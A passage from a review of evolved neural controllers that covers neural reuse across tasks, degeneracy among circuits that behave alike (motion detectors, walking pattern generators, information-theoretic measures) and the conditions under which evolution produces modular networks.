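The match covers only one phase, so anyone who recorded whole trials could tell the tasks apart. Someone who recorded the interneurons and motors only during that phase would also have to record the sensory neurons, or watch the agent, to know which task it was doing. Candadai and Izquierdo report this analysis only for the best agent, so it shows that shared transients can occur but not how common they are.

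In earlier work, the difference between behaviours came from a change of body. Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network*, evolved one network for both walking and chemotaxis (moving towards the source of a chemical). According to Candadai and Izquierdo, the network produced walking in one body and chemotaxis in another without any change to its parameters. A diagram of the network would be the same for both bodies, so it couldn't show by itself which behaviour to expect. The 2018 agent is harder to read because it uses the same sensors and motors for both tasks, so its body doesn't show which behaviour to expect either.

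### Where the behaviours partly separate

A network that serves two behaviours can still contain a neuron that takes part in only one. In *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017) evolved agents with spiking interneurons, which send brief pulses instead of a continuous signal, to catch circles and avoid lines. They ran 100 searches for each network size from one to six interneurons. One interneuron was never enough, and networks with two worked as reliably as larger ones.

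The best agent with three interneurons scored 97.8%. In circle trials, two of the interneurons controlled the scanning movements, and the third fired towards the end, when the agent had to centre itself precisely. The third neuron was silent when the agent avoided a line, which doesn't take such fine control.

Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo also estimated which interneurons influenced one another in each trial. They used transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of neuron $J$ helps to predict neuron $I$ once the past of $I$ is known:

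$$T_{J\to I} = \left\langle \log_2 \frac{P(x \mid x', y)}{P(x \mid x')} \right\rangle.$$

Here $x$ records whether neuron $I$ fires at a given step, $x'$ whether it fired one step before, and $y$ whether neuron $J$ fired a chosen number of steps earlier. The angle brackets stand for the average over all steps of the trial. If $J$ adds nothing to the prediction, the two conditional probabilities are equal, so the logarithm and the transfer entropy are both zero.

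The resulting pattern of influences is the trial's effective network, which can differ between trials even though the wiring stays the same. For the best three-interneuron agent, the effective networks from 24 circle trials and 24 line trials separated completely into two groups, one for each shape.

Every agent with the clearest possible separation between effective networks performed well, but some agents with a fitness of at least 90% had no measurable separation. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo conclude that separate effective networks are sufficient for high performance but not necessary. They extend this to all categorisation tasks, but a correlation from one task is weak support for such a general claim. The method also averages over each trial and leaves out the links from the sensors and to the motors, so it could miss a separation that lasts only briefly or depends on those links.

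Benson, Candadai and Izquierdo also found different levels of reuse in networks that performed the same behaviours (*Neural reuse in multifunctional neural networks for control tasks*, 2020). Each network kept an inverted pendulum up, balanced a pole on a cart and made a one-legged body walk. Signals in these networks run only forwards, so reuse doesn't require feedback loops. Benson and colleagues used "information lesions" of single neurons to measure how much each contributed to each task.

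They also tested whether one can estimate a neuron's contribution from its activity alone. Mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, was a better guide than how much the neuron's activity varied. A neuron whose activity varies a lot during a task isn't necessarily important to it.

### A network with a signal for each task

In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026), Claret, O'Neill and colleagues evolved a network that does receive an explicit signal for each task. It has about ten hidden neurons and no body, and computes five logic functions of two inputs. The correct outputs are as follows:

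| Inputs | AND | OR | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signal consists of four numbers that the experimenters chose by hand. Three adjust how strongly each neuron responds, where its threshold lies and how much of its output gets through. The fourth can reverse the network's final answer, which turns AND into NAND and OR into NOR. The experimenters also switch the function that all hidden neurons apply to their input, using a sine wave, which can rise and fall, for XOR and a curve that only rises for the other tasks. The connections and their weights stay the same for every task. All 30 runs produced a network that solved all five tasks, after a median of 14 generations.

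When Claret and colleagues used the same four numbers for every task, no run succeeded on all five. XOR still reached 100%, but the other four tasks stayed at exactly 50%, the level of chance. XOR still worked because it kept its own sine function, which was in effect another task signal.

The truth table explains why the rest stopped at 50%. Without any difference in signal or function, the network has to give the same answers for AND, OR, NAND and NOR. If it is right on a fraction $a$ of the input pairs for AND, it is right on $1-a$ for NAND. With $b$ for OR, the fraction for NOR is $1-b$. Fitness is the product of the accuracies, so these four tasks contribute

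$$a(1-a)\,b(1-b),$$

which is largest when $a$ and $b$ are both one half. A network that answers 1 only to the inputs 0, 1 achieves this. Scoring 50% on all four tasks is therefore the best that any network could do under that fitness function.

A shared network may not need a task signal if its inputs reveal the task. AND and OR can require different answers to the same pair of inputs, so the network can't tell from that pair alone which answer is wanted. A falling circle and a swinging pole, however, produce different inputs over time, and the agent's own movements make them differ further, so the agent can potentially identify the task from what it sees. Claret and colleagues list the need for an explicit task identity as a limitation and suggest that a future system could infer it from its inputs. They also note that an agent with a body might change the task by moving.

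The signal makes the network easier to read because it shows which task is active, so a reader can examine the hidden neurons separately under each setting. Candadai and Izquierdo's agent has no such signal.

### What overlap does to "the steering neuron"

A researcher who studied the two-interneuron agent with falling objects only would probably conclude that both interneurons were essential, because silencing either would leave one, and the searches found no one-interneuron network that could do the task. Since the agent can only move sideways, the researcher might call either one "the steering neuron". That name would be roughly accurate, but it wouldn't distinguish the two neurons or show that the agent can also balance a pole. If the researcher then tested the agent with the pole, silencing each neuron again would probably suggest that both were "balancing neurons" as well.

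A label is more useful if it includes the conditions under which it holds. The third neuron in the spiking agent could be described as firing when the agent centres itself under a circle. If that is right, removing the neuron should leave line-avoiding unchanged, because a spiking neuron that never fires sends nothing to the others. In the agent that balances a pole, the interneurons are better described together, as keeping an object on one ray. This covers part of both tasks, but it depends on the body and on earlier events in the trial, and it doesn't divide into one job for each neuron.

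Even careful labels for one network's neurons may not apply to a closely related network. In Setzler and Izquierdo's alternating populations, two agents had nearly the same wiring, but one caught circles and the other avoided them. Someone who copied the labels from the first agent to the second could mistake avoiding for catching.

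## Degeneracy: many different circuits for the same behaviour

Networks can also behave alike with little wiring in common, as C1 and C2 did. But those are only two networks, and the Sussex group picked them for their high scores. Other researchers have run the same evolutionary search dozens of times and compared the resulting networks, which gives a better idea of how much the circuits for one task can differ.

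### From genes to score

A network's genes affect its score only through several intermediate steps, and differences can disappear at each one. Smith, Philippides and colleagues, in *Neutrality and ruggedness in robot landscapes*, separate three such steps in an evolved robot controller:

1. Different genotypes can code for the same network. If a gene can take any value from 0 to 99 but only decides whether some property is on or off, most changes to it do nothing.
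2. Different networks can turn the same sensor readings into the same motor commands.
3. Different ways of turning readings into commands can earn the same score. The robot in this study had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square, and its score was the fraction of the starting distance it had covered by the end of the trial. The route didn't matter.

A mutation that leaves the score unchanged is neutral. Selection has no effect on neutral differences, so a population can drift from one wiring to another while its behaviour stays equally good. Two runs that begin with different random networks and then drift separately are unlikely to end up with the same circuit.

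Smith and colleagues also tested whether neutral mutations speed up evolution. In their networks, called GasNets, nodes can release a simulated gas that changes how strongly nearby nodes respond. One variant made more mutations neutral. Another let the gas spread from a point away from the node, so that mutations could alter the gas signals without disturbing the ordinary connections. Neither change made evolution significantly faster by itself. With both, the median run needed 512 generations to succeed reliably, compared with 1,201 for the original design, over 40 runs each. Neutral mutations apparently help when evolution can also adjust the gas signals and the connections separately.

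At the second step, Smith and colleagues counted only mutations that left every connection in the network the same, so this experiment doesn't show how many different circuits can do the task. Networks with different connections and equal scores belong to the third step, which they set aside because it depends so heavily on the task.

### Seventy-five motion detectors

Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018), in *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, chose a task small enough to test on every possible input. A network reads two neighbouring on/off sensors at two successive moments, which gives 16 possible patterns. It must classify each pattern as movement in one direction, movement in the other direction, or no movement.

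The standard solution is the Reichardt detector, which Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed in the 1950s. It delays the signal from each sensor and compares it with the later signal from the other. Write $a$ and $b$ for the left and right sensors at the first moment, and $a'$ and $b'$ for the same sensors at the second. The detector computes

$$R = a\,b' - b\,a'.$$

The product $ab'$ is 1 if the left sensor was on first and the right sensor was on next, which suggests movement to the right. The product $ba'$ is 1 if the order was reversed, which suggests movement to the left. Over the 16 patterns, $R$ is 1 three times, −1 three times and 0 ten times. The zeros include the pattern in which the two products cancel because all four readings are on.

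The evolved networks, called Markov brains, have sixteen neurons that are either on or off. Two are sensory, two are outputs and twelve are hidden. Logic gates connect the neurons, and each gate reads two neurons and sets another at the next time step, following one of 16 possible rules. A network signals movement to the right with two active outputs, no movement with one, and movement to the left with none, so the correct number of active outputs is $1 + R$.

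Four gates are enough for this. Two of them copy the first readings of the sensors into hidden neurons, and the other two set the outputs:

$$O_1 = a \text{ AND } b', \qquad O_2 = \text{NOT}\,(b \text{ AND } a').$$

Adding them up gives $ab' + 1 - ba'$, which is $1 + R$.

Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues evolved 100 populations of 100 networks each. The initial genomes were random but contained at least four gates, and mutation could change, delete or duplicate parts of them. The main text gives the length of the runs as 10,000 generations, but the list of settings gives 2,000. A correct answer scored 10 points if something had moved and 3 points if nothing had, because patterns without movement are more common. In 75 of the 100 populations, the best network got all 16 patterns right.

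The researchers then removed the gates of these 75 networks one at a time and measured the score again. The number of essential gates, those whose removal lowered the score, ranged from two to ten, with a mean of 4.82. Even more gates could be removed without changing the score. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues call these gates redundant, using the word more broadly than this report does to cover identical copies, different circuits that can stand in for one another, and gates that do nothing. A network with two essential gates may also rely on others, since removing one gate at a time can miss gates that have backups.

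The six most common gate types were the same among essential and redundant gates. This could mean that evolution uses whichever gates fit most easily into a working circuit, or that the redundant gates protect against the loss of essential ones.

It's harder to say how different the 75 circuits are, because the study compared only the number and types of their gates. The twelve hidden neurons are interchangeable, so a circuit that uses all of them can be labelled in about 479 million ways (12 factorial), and two wiring diagrams of the same circuit may look unrelated. Gate counts don't depend on the labels, so the range from two to ten gates reflects real differences. Some of these differences may be in how many backups a network has, rather than in how it detects motion.

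### Evolution from a hand-built detector

To test whether the extra gates were left over from each population's random beginnings, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues hand-wrote a simple Reichardt detector with a perfect score and used it as the ancestor of another 100 populations. The descendants gained gates, including essential ones, even though their scores couldn't improve. This suggests that random beginnings alone don't explain the extra gates.

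One reason for this could be selection for mutational robustness, a network's ability to keep working after random changes to its genome. Suppose a network has five essential gates, and each of its offspring loses each gate with probability $u$. An offspring keeps all five with probability $(1-u)^5$. If every gate has a backup that can take over, an offspring fails only when it loses both a gate and its backup, so it keeps working with probability $(1-u^2)^5$.

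| Chance of losing each gate | Working offspring without backups | Working offspring with backups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | more than 99.99% |

Both parents score the same, but at the higher mutation rate the one with backups leaves many more working offspring. At the lower rate its advantage is about half a percentage point, which chance could easily outweigh in a small population.

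Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues measured mutational sensitivity, the opposite of robustness, as the sum of the score losses from removing each gate on its own. In the four-gate design above, a perfect score is 90 points. If a neuron stays off once its gate is gone, removing the gate for $O_2$ lowers the score by 57 points and removing any of the other three lowers it by 33, so the losses add up to 156 points, or 173% of the perfect score. If a second gate for $O_2$ could take over completely, removing either one would not lower the score. The losses would then add up to 99 points, or 110%, so the network would be less fragile despite being larger.

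The evolved descendants were generally less sensitive than their hand-written ancestor, which fits the idea that selection favoured backups, but some became more sensitive. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues suggest that these may have evolved protection against several mutations at once, which single removals wouldn't reveal, or that some gates accumulated without giving an advantage. A lower mutation rate would have tested the robustness explanation more directly, but the study used the same protocol throughout.

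They list several features of the experiment that probably made the networks larger: gates carried no penalty, mutation was very frequent, and selection acted on only one ability. They expect a lower mutation rate to give simpler circuits but don't know how much simpler. They also cite anatomical evidence that real brains don't seem to minimise the length of their wiring, so the lack of a penalty may be less artificial than it sounds. Still, the figure of 4.82 essential gates applies to these settings and shouldn't be taken as typical of evolved networks.

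### Walking circuits with shared dynamics

Counting gates does not show whether different circuits work in the same way at a more abstract level. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, looked for such a level in central pattern generators, circuits that produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. They evolved three populations of walking circuits, with three, four and five neurons respectively. The connections and parameters varied a lot from circuit to circuit.

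The ten best circuits of each size could all be divided into "dynamical modules", groups of neurons that switch together from one nearly stable state to another while the input from the rest of the network stays roughly constant. Modules are defined by this shared switching, not by dense connections. Each module has several stable states, as a single self-exciting neuron can. When one module switches, it pushes the next out of its stable state, so that it switches too, and this continues around a closed loop to produce the walking rhythm.

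An explanation at this level can cover circuits with quite different weights and biases. The equation for a continuous-time recurrent network shows one way this can happen. If neuron $j$ stays fully on throughout the walking cycle, it adds a constant $w_{ji}$ to the input of neuron $i$. Raising $w_{ji}$ by 1 and lowering the bias $\theta_i$ by 1 then leaves the output of neuron $i$ unchanged. If neuron $j$ stays off instead, $w_{ji}$ can have any value. Circuits that differ only in these ways would walk identically, even though their weights would look different in a list.

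Beer and colleagues attribute the variety of circuits to degeneracy between parameters and dynamics, between dynamics and behaviour, and between behaviour and fitness. They also found that relating neural activity to behaviour required analysing the body's mechanics.

The shared principles still leave much to work out about a particular circuit. Its modules can be arranged in several ways, which Beer and colleagues listed using a combinatorial analysis. They could sometimes assign a specific role to a module with only one neuron. In many circuits, though, the modules changed during a single cycle, so a neuron's grouping was valid for only part of a step. The ten best circuits of each size were also selected for walking well, so they may have more in common than an average sample would.

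### Putting a number on degeneracy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure of degeneracy in 1999 that doesn't require anyone to interpret a circuit. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, describe the procedure. One injects random noise into some of a system's parts and measures the mutual information between those parts and the output $O$, which is

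$$MI(X;O) = H(X) + H(O) - H(X,O),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a system $X$ of $n$ parts, the degeneracy is

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\big\langle MI(X_j^k;O)\big\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI(X;O)\right].$$

Here $X_j^k$ is a subset of $k$ parts, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of that size. If every part contributed separate information, half of the parts would carry half of the total on average, and $D$ would be zero. $D$ is positive if small groups carry more than their proportional share, which means the contributions of different groups overlap.

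With only two parts, $A$ and $B$, the term for $k=2$ vanishes and the formula becomes

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[MI(A;O) + MI(B;O) - MI(AB;O)\big].$$

*Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II* (2016) uses the same bracketed expression for networks governed by differential equations, which include continuous-time recurrent networks. For an example calculation, we can assume that both parts are off unless noise reaches them, and that noise turns a part on or off with equal probability.

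| Connection to the output | $MI(A;O)$ | $MI(B;O)$ | $MI(AB;O)$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ have separate outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| either $A$ or $B$ can start the motor | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| the motor needs both $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.41 |

When either part can start the motor, noise in $A$ alone or $B$ alone determines the output, which gives 1 bit in each case. With noise in both, the motor runs three quarters of the time, so the output's entropy is 0.81 bits. The result is $(1 + 1 - 0.81)/2 = 0.59$. When the motor needs both parts, neither can affect the output alone, so the value is negative.

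The 0.59 would be the same whether $A$ and $B$ were identical copies or a self-exciting unit and a pair of units that excite each other. The companion measure of redundancy adds up the information from the single parts and subtracts the information from the whole system, so for two parts it is twice the degeneracy. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, define degeneracy and redundancy only by the parts' effects on the output, and describe a purely redundant system as having low degeneracy. The two-part formula doesn't support that distinction. Separating degeneracy from redundancy in the sense of identical copies still requires looking at the circuits.

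The measure has practical problems too. In *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) point out that the redundancy version yields a single number without showing which parts are redundant. They also calculate that a network of 100 nodes can be split in two in more than $10^{30}$ ways, far too many to average over. Size would be less of a problem for the early robot controllers, since C1's fifteen units form only 32,767 subsets.

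A high degeneracy value can also be misleading. When Kocaoglu and Alexander cut the connections in simulated ten-node networks, the measured degeneracy rose. It should have fallen, since degeneracy is supposed to reflect parts that can cover for one another. They suspected that the isolated nodes were distorting the result because their activity never changed. Once every node had a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered the value.

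### The same problem in living circuits

Degeneracy is common in animals as well. Edelman and Gally argued in 2001 that it occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations, and that natural selection requires it and inevitably produces it. Different parts that can do the same job keep an organism working after damage, and their differences provide variation that selection can act on when conditions change.

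The best-known example in neural circuits comes from Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), who simulated the pyloric circuit, a small network that drives rhythmic movements in the stomach of crustaceans. According to Paclet and Duprat, the study varied seven synaptic strengths and the properties of three types of neuron, which gave about 20 million versions. About 2% of these, or some 400,000 circuits, met all fifteen criteria taken from recordings of real animals. Synaptic strengths differed up to a hundredfold among the circuits that passed, but one synapse was always weak, which nobody could have discovered from a single circuit.

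Prinz and colleagues made their circuits by systematically varying parameters, not by evolution, so their result is about how many solutions exist, not which ones selection would find. It still suggests that the variety in evolved networks isn't just a product of spare logic gates and frequent mutation.

Each of the 20 million circuits ran under only one condition, which leaves open whether the successful ones would react alike to a new one. Powell and colleagues (2021) tested this with another circuit in the crab's stomach, one that can produce nearly the same chewing rhythm by two different mechanisms. As Paclet and Duprat report, a hormone affected the two rhythms differently, although it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron, but a signal from a sensory neuron had similar effects on both. So two circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can respond similarly to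 one change and differently to another.

The 75 motion detectors could differ in this way too. They give the same outputs for all 16 patterns, which is a complete test of that task. But the networks have memory, and the task used readings from only two moments. Their outputs might differ after a third pair of readings, because selection never rewarded any particular response to it.

Whether two circuits do the same thing also depends on which output is compared, such as the smoothness of a movement or the muscle activity behind it. Paclet and Duprat describe a model by Cattaert and colleagues (2026) in which a spinal network of 12 neurons moves an elbow with two muscles. Without feedback from the tendons, the arm could still move smoothly, though more slowly and over a smaller range. But the muscles never produced the three-burst pattern of activity that accompanies fast movements in the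 full model.

### What carries over to the next circuit

Some facts hold for every successful network because they follow from the task, so we can know them without dissecting any network. In the motion-detection task, suppose both sensors are on at the second moment. Then $R = a - b$, so the correct answer depends on which of three cases held at the first moment: only the left sensor was on, only the right sensor was on, or both were in the same state. A single on/off neuron can't distinguish three cases. All 75 networks must therefore use at least two neurons to carry information from the first moment to the second.

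A dissected circuit shows in detail one way a network can meet such a requirement, and it can suggest what to look for in other networks, as the dynamical modules did for walking. The labels given to its individual neurons don't carry over, though. If one of them stores the left sensor's reading, another network may have no single neuron that stores that reading unaltered.

Dissecting more circuits helps, but rather slowly. Suppose researchers pick $n$ successful circuits at random from the runs of one experiment and find some feature in all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of successful circuits that lack the feature is then below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This limit is 95% after one circuit, 26% after ten and about 4% after 75. The calculation doesn't apply to C1, C2 and the walking circuits, because researchers chose them for their high scores. Even a feature that all of them shared might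 be less common among lower-scoring successful circuits.

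## When evolution produces separate parts, and when it does not

If a network divides into modules, a reader can study one group of parts at a time. This helps most when each module does something an observer could name, such as finding an object or dropping it. Only some evolved modules can be described this way, and in many experiments evolution has produced no modules at all.

### A robot that clears an arena

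In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) evolved controllers for a Khepera, a round robot 55 millimetres wide with two wheels and a gripper. The robot had to pick up five small cylinders, one at a time, and drop them outside a walled arena. It had six infrared sensors at the front and a light barrier that detected whether the gripper held anything. Four motor outputs set the wheel speeds and made the gripper pick up or release a cylinder.

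The task is difficult because almost identical sensor readings can require opposite actions. A robot facing a cylinder should approach it if the gripper is empty and avoid it if the gripper is full. Only one of the seven readings differs between the two cases. Nolfi expected modules to help, and compared five architectures.

| Architecture | Organisation | Evolved bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | direct links from sensors to motors | 256 |
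| B | one hidden layer of four units | 416 |
| C | two extra units that feed back into the network | 480 |
| D | two modules with roles set by the designer, one for an empty gripper and one for a full one | 480 |
| E | two competing modules for each motor output, free to take any role | 1,024 |

In architecture E, each module has an output neuron and a selector neuron. At every time step, the module with the more active selector controls the motor. The designer decides how many modules are available, and evolution determines what they do and whether they are used.

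Nolfi ran ten searches of 1,000 generations for each architecture. In simulation, architecture E, the one with free modules, improved fastest, but by the end only A was clearly behind. The difference was larger on the physical robot, where the best controller from each run had 5,000 time steps to remove all five cylinders without a mistake, such as hitting a wall or trying to grasp one. Seven of the ten E controllers succeeded, compared with one or two of ten for every other architecture, including the one with the designer's modules. E also had more than twice as many evolved bits as any other architecture, so its free modules may not explain the whole advantage.

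The free modules didn't correspond to acts such as finding or dropping an object. One of the most successful controllers used a single module for each of three motor outputs and two modules for the right wheel. Both right-wheel modules were active while the robot searched for a cylinder and while it carried one to the wall. Nolfi mapped which of the two would take control in 14,400 situations, covering 180 orientations and 20 distances, for walls and cylinders, with the gripper full or empty. One module drove the wheel backwards when something was within about 30 millimetres and roughly 100 degrees either side of straight ahead. Otherwise, the other module drove it forwards.

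Nolfi calls an observer's account of behaviour, in words like "approach", the distal description. The proximal description is how the robot responds to each sensor reading. The modules matched the proximal description. Searching for a cylinder and searching for a wall mostly require the same responses, because the robot can tell the two apart from only a few positions. Separate modules for the two acts would each have to learn those shared responses, and they would need a selector that could always distinguish walls from cylinders, which is harder than approaching or avoiding either.

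A reader can still describe the modules briefly, as one for "something close ahead" and one for everything else. An engineer who started from a list of actions would probably not have chosen this division.

### How duplicated modules acquired separate jobs

In a later experiment with the same task, evolved modules corresponded more closely to an observer's categories. In *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues (2000) started with one module per motor output and let mutations duplicate each module at most once. They compared the results with Nolfi's architecture E, which has two modules per output from the start.

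They divided the task into two acts: finding and picking up a cylinder, and finding a wall and releasing the cylinder. They used a chi-square test to measure how closely the choice of modules followed the current act. The association was significant in all ten runs with duplication but in only five of ten with the ready-made pairs. The two architectures performed equally well after 1,000 generations, perhaps because both were close to the best possible score.

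To see how the specialisation arose, Calabretta and colleagues traced the ancestors of one successful controller, from a run with particularly clear results.

1. In generation 329, the left-wheel module duplicated. The copies were identical, so the robot behaved as before.
2. In generation 330, two mutations changed the selector of one copy. The copies now took turns, almost always according to whether the robot was carrying something. This still had no effect on behaviour, because their output neurons were identical.
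3. In generation 331, a mutation changed one output weight in that copy from 4.04 to 4.67, and the robot's performance improved. Undoing the mutation lowered performance, and so did making the same change in the other copy.
4. In generation 332, two more mutations completed the switch, and from then on the copies changed over every time the robot picked up or released a cylinder.

The published weights show why the final switch is so reliable. If they are listed in the same order as the sensors, the second copy's selector input exceeds the first's by about

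$$\Delta = 0.2\,s_3 - 5.3\,s_4 + 10.1\,s_7 - 0.3,$$

where $s_3$ and $s_4$ are infrared readings between 0 and 1, and $s_7$ is 1 if the gripper is full and 0 if it is empty. With an empty gripper, $\Delta$ is at most −0.1, so the first copy always controls the wheel. With a full gripper it is at least 4.5, so the second copy always does. The labels "left wheel when empty" and "left wheel when carrying" are accurate here.

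Duplication probably helps because the copies start out identical, so evolution can change the switch between them without hurting performance until they differ. Ready-made pairs start with different random weights, so a change in the switch immediately changes the robot's behaviour, often for the worse. Calabretta and colleagues warn that their test doesn't establish a one-to-one match between modules and acts. A module can be mainly responsible for one act and still contribute to the other.

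### Goals that change but share sub-problems

In both robot experiments, evolution started with modules, or at least with a way to copy them. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon asked whether modules could arise without either. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), their logic circuits and neural networks did not become modular under a fixed goal, but did when the goal kept changing to a new combination of the same sub-problems. Kashtan and Alon changed the goal every 20 generations.

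One of their tasks uses a simple artificial retina with eight pixels. The network has to report whether there is an object, meaning one of certain patterns, on both the left half and the right half. The goal then changes, and an object on either half is enough. Suppose one module outputs $L = 1$ if there is an object on the left and $L = -1$ if there isn't, and another module computes $R$ in the same way for the right. The final unit answers yes if

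$$L + R + b \ge 0.$$

Both sides must contain an object when $b = -1$, but one side is enough when $b = 0$. A modular network can therefore adapt to the new goal by changing one threshold, whereas a tangled network may need many changes. If the goal changes often, lineages that can adapt quickly have an advantage each time.

The new goals need to share sub-problems with the old ones, since random changes of goal did not produce modules. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, note that when the goal stays constant, even a network that starts out modular rapidly evolves connections that improve its score and make it less modular.

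*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. How mutations work can matter too. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals led to modular networks when mutations multiplied connection strengths by random numbers, but not when they added random numbers. Multiplying a weak connection of 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, so it stays weak. Adding 0.5 instead gives 0.51, which can reconnect two modules that had nearly separated.

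Evidence from other systems is mixed. Parter and colleagues found that bacteria from more variable environments tended to have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questioned this link. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites adapted to each other. Modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target changed.

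Modules can also evolve without changing goals. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) selected gene networks that could produce new patterns of activity while keeping their old ones. Modules evolved because they stopped the patterns from interfering with one another. But networks that perform several tasks don't always evolve modules. The agent that caught circles and balanced a pole used the same two neurons for both tasks.

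### A cost on connections

The Sussex group had expected penalising links to give more concise networks. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a related idea on the retina task, with the goal fixed at "both sides". In one condition, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all links. Because performance mattered more, the algorithm considered cost only 25% of the time. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation.

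They measured modularity with a score called $Q$, which compares the number of links inside modules with the number expected by chance. For a network with $E$ links,

$$Q = \sum_m \left[\frac{e_m}{E} - \frac{a_m b_m}{E^2}\right],$$

where $e_m$ is the number of links inside module $m$, $a_m$ is the number that start there and $b_m$ is the number that end there. If a network divides into two halves with equal numbers of links starting and ending in each, this reduces to $Q = \tfrac{1}{2} - c$, where $c$ is the fraction of links that cross between the halves. A score of 0.42 then means that 8% of links cross, and 0.18 means that 32% do. Networks with more modules don't follow this simple formula, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

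| Median result or share of runs | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Separate nodes that solve the left and right sub-problems | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

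A separate search found perfect networks with many combinations of cost and modularity, but those with the lowest cost were modular. For modularity to evolve, selection has to favour networks with lower cost. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a link than to add one left the networks with as many links as before, and they did not become modular.

The threshold example helps explain the median of three generations. In these simulations, each unit's threshold had a 1 in 24 chance of changing, with increases and decreases equally likely. About 20 of 1,000 copies of a suitable modular network would therefore get the required increase in the first generation, although other mutations would spoil some of them.

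Clune and colleagues also checked whether the modules appeared only because the left inputs were close together. $Q$ was still 0.35 after they shuffled the positions of the inputs, and the results were similar when they based the cost on the number of links instead of their length. A connection cost alone produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at best, and the two together produced more. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), a connection cost led to networks that solved a logic problem by combining the solutions of smaller problems, and these networks adapted faster to new problems.

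All of these networks classified patterns or computed logic functions, and none controlled a body. An engineer could still add a connection cost when evolving a robot controller. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) treats such pressures on a network's structure as tools for matching the network to its problem, whether or not they explain modularity in nature.

### Modular wiring without separate functions

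Clune and colleagues state that functional modules make evolved networks easier to understand, though they didn't test this with readers. Their results show that a high modularity score ($Q$) doesn't guarantee such modules. In 44% of the runs with a connection cost, the left and right inputs did not fall into separate modules. The connection cost also increased modularity on a task where the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The answer depends on all eight pixels, so the task has no left and right sub-problems, and a reader who looked for a separate function in each module could be misled.

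Parts can have distinct functions even in a network with no modular wiring. If every neuron links to every neuron, including itself, the modularity score $Q$ is zero however the neurons are divided, because it is calculated from the number of links, not their strengths. But some of those links may be too weak to matter, or neurons may switch in groups, as they did in the walking circuits that Beer and colleagues analysed. Finding these functions requires the connection weights and recordings of the neurons' activity.

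### A task that plain evolution failed to solve

Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016), in *Sooner than Expected*, went further and argued that evolution can fail altogether if nothing encourages modules. They proposed a "simplest task to fail", which they named Wankelmut, a German word for fickleness. An agent on a line has to climb a gradient to a high threshold, descend to a low one, and then climb again, and so on. It senses the gradient on its left and right, as $S_L$ and $S_R$. With a memory $m$ that is 1 for climbing and −1 for descending, a hand-written program needs only two rules:

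- Move left if $m S_L > m S_R$, and right otherwise.
- Reverse the sign of $m$ if $m(S_L + S_R)/2 > 0.95$.

Schmickl and colleagues evolved simple recurrent networks and continuous-time recurrent networks, each with eleven neurons, under several fitness functions, with 30 runs per setting. None of these searches produced the behaviour. In a fixed landscape, the best networks learned a path instead of following the gradient, and they failed when the landscape was reversed. When every step earned points for position, agents waited just short of the threshold and outscored the hand-written program without switching. Some networks made the first switch but never switched back.

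Their explanation is that evolving the downhill behaviour destroys the uphill one, and that a switch between them is useless until both exist. They predict that any evolutionary method will fail unless it encourages modules and protects functions that have already evolved.

The searches may have failed for reasons other than a lack of modules. Each run tested about 45,000 candidates, compared with 25 million in the retina experiment, and none used a connection cost or changing combinations of goals. Mutations added random amounts to the weights, and this kind of mutation failed to produce modules in *Mutation rules*. A reviewer of *Wankelmut*, the longer 2021 version, asked for better justification of several important claims.

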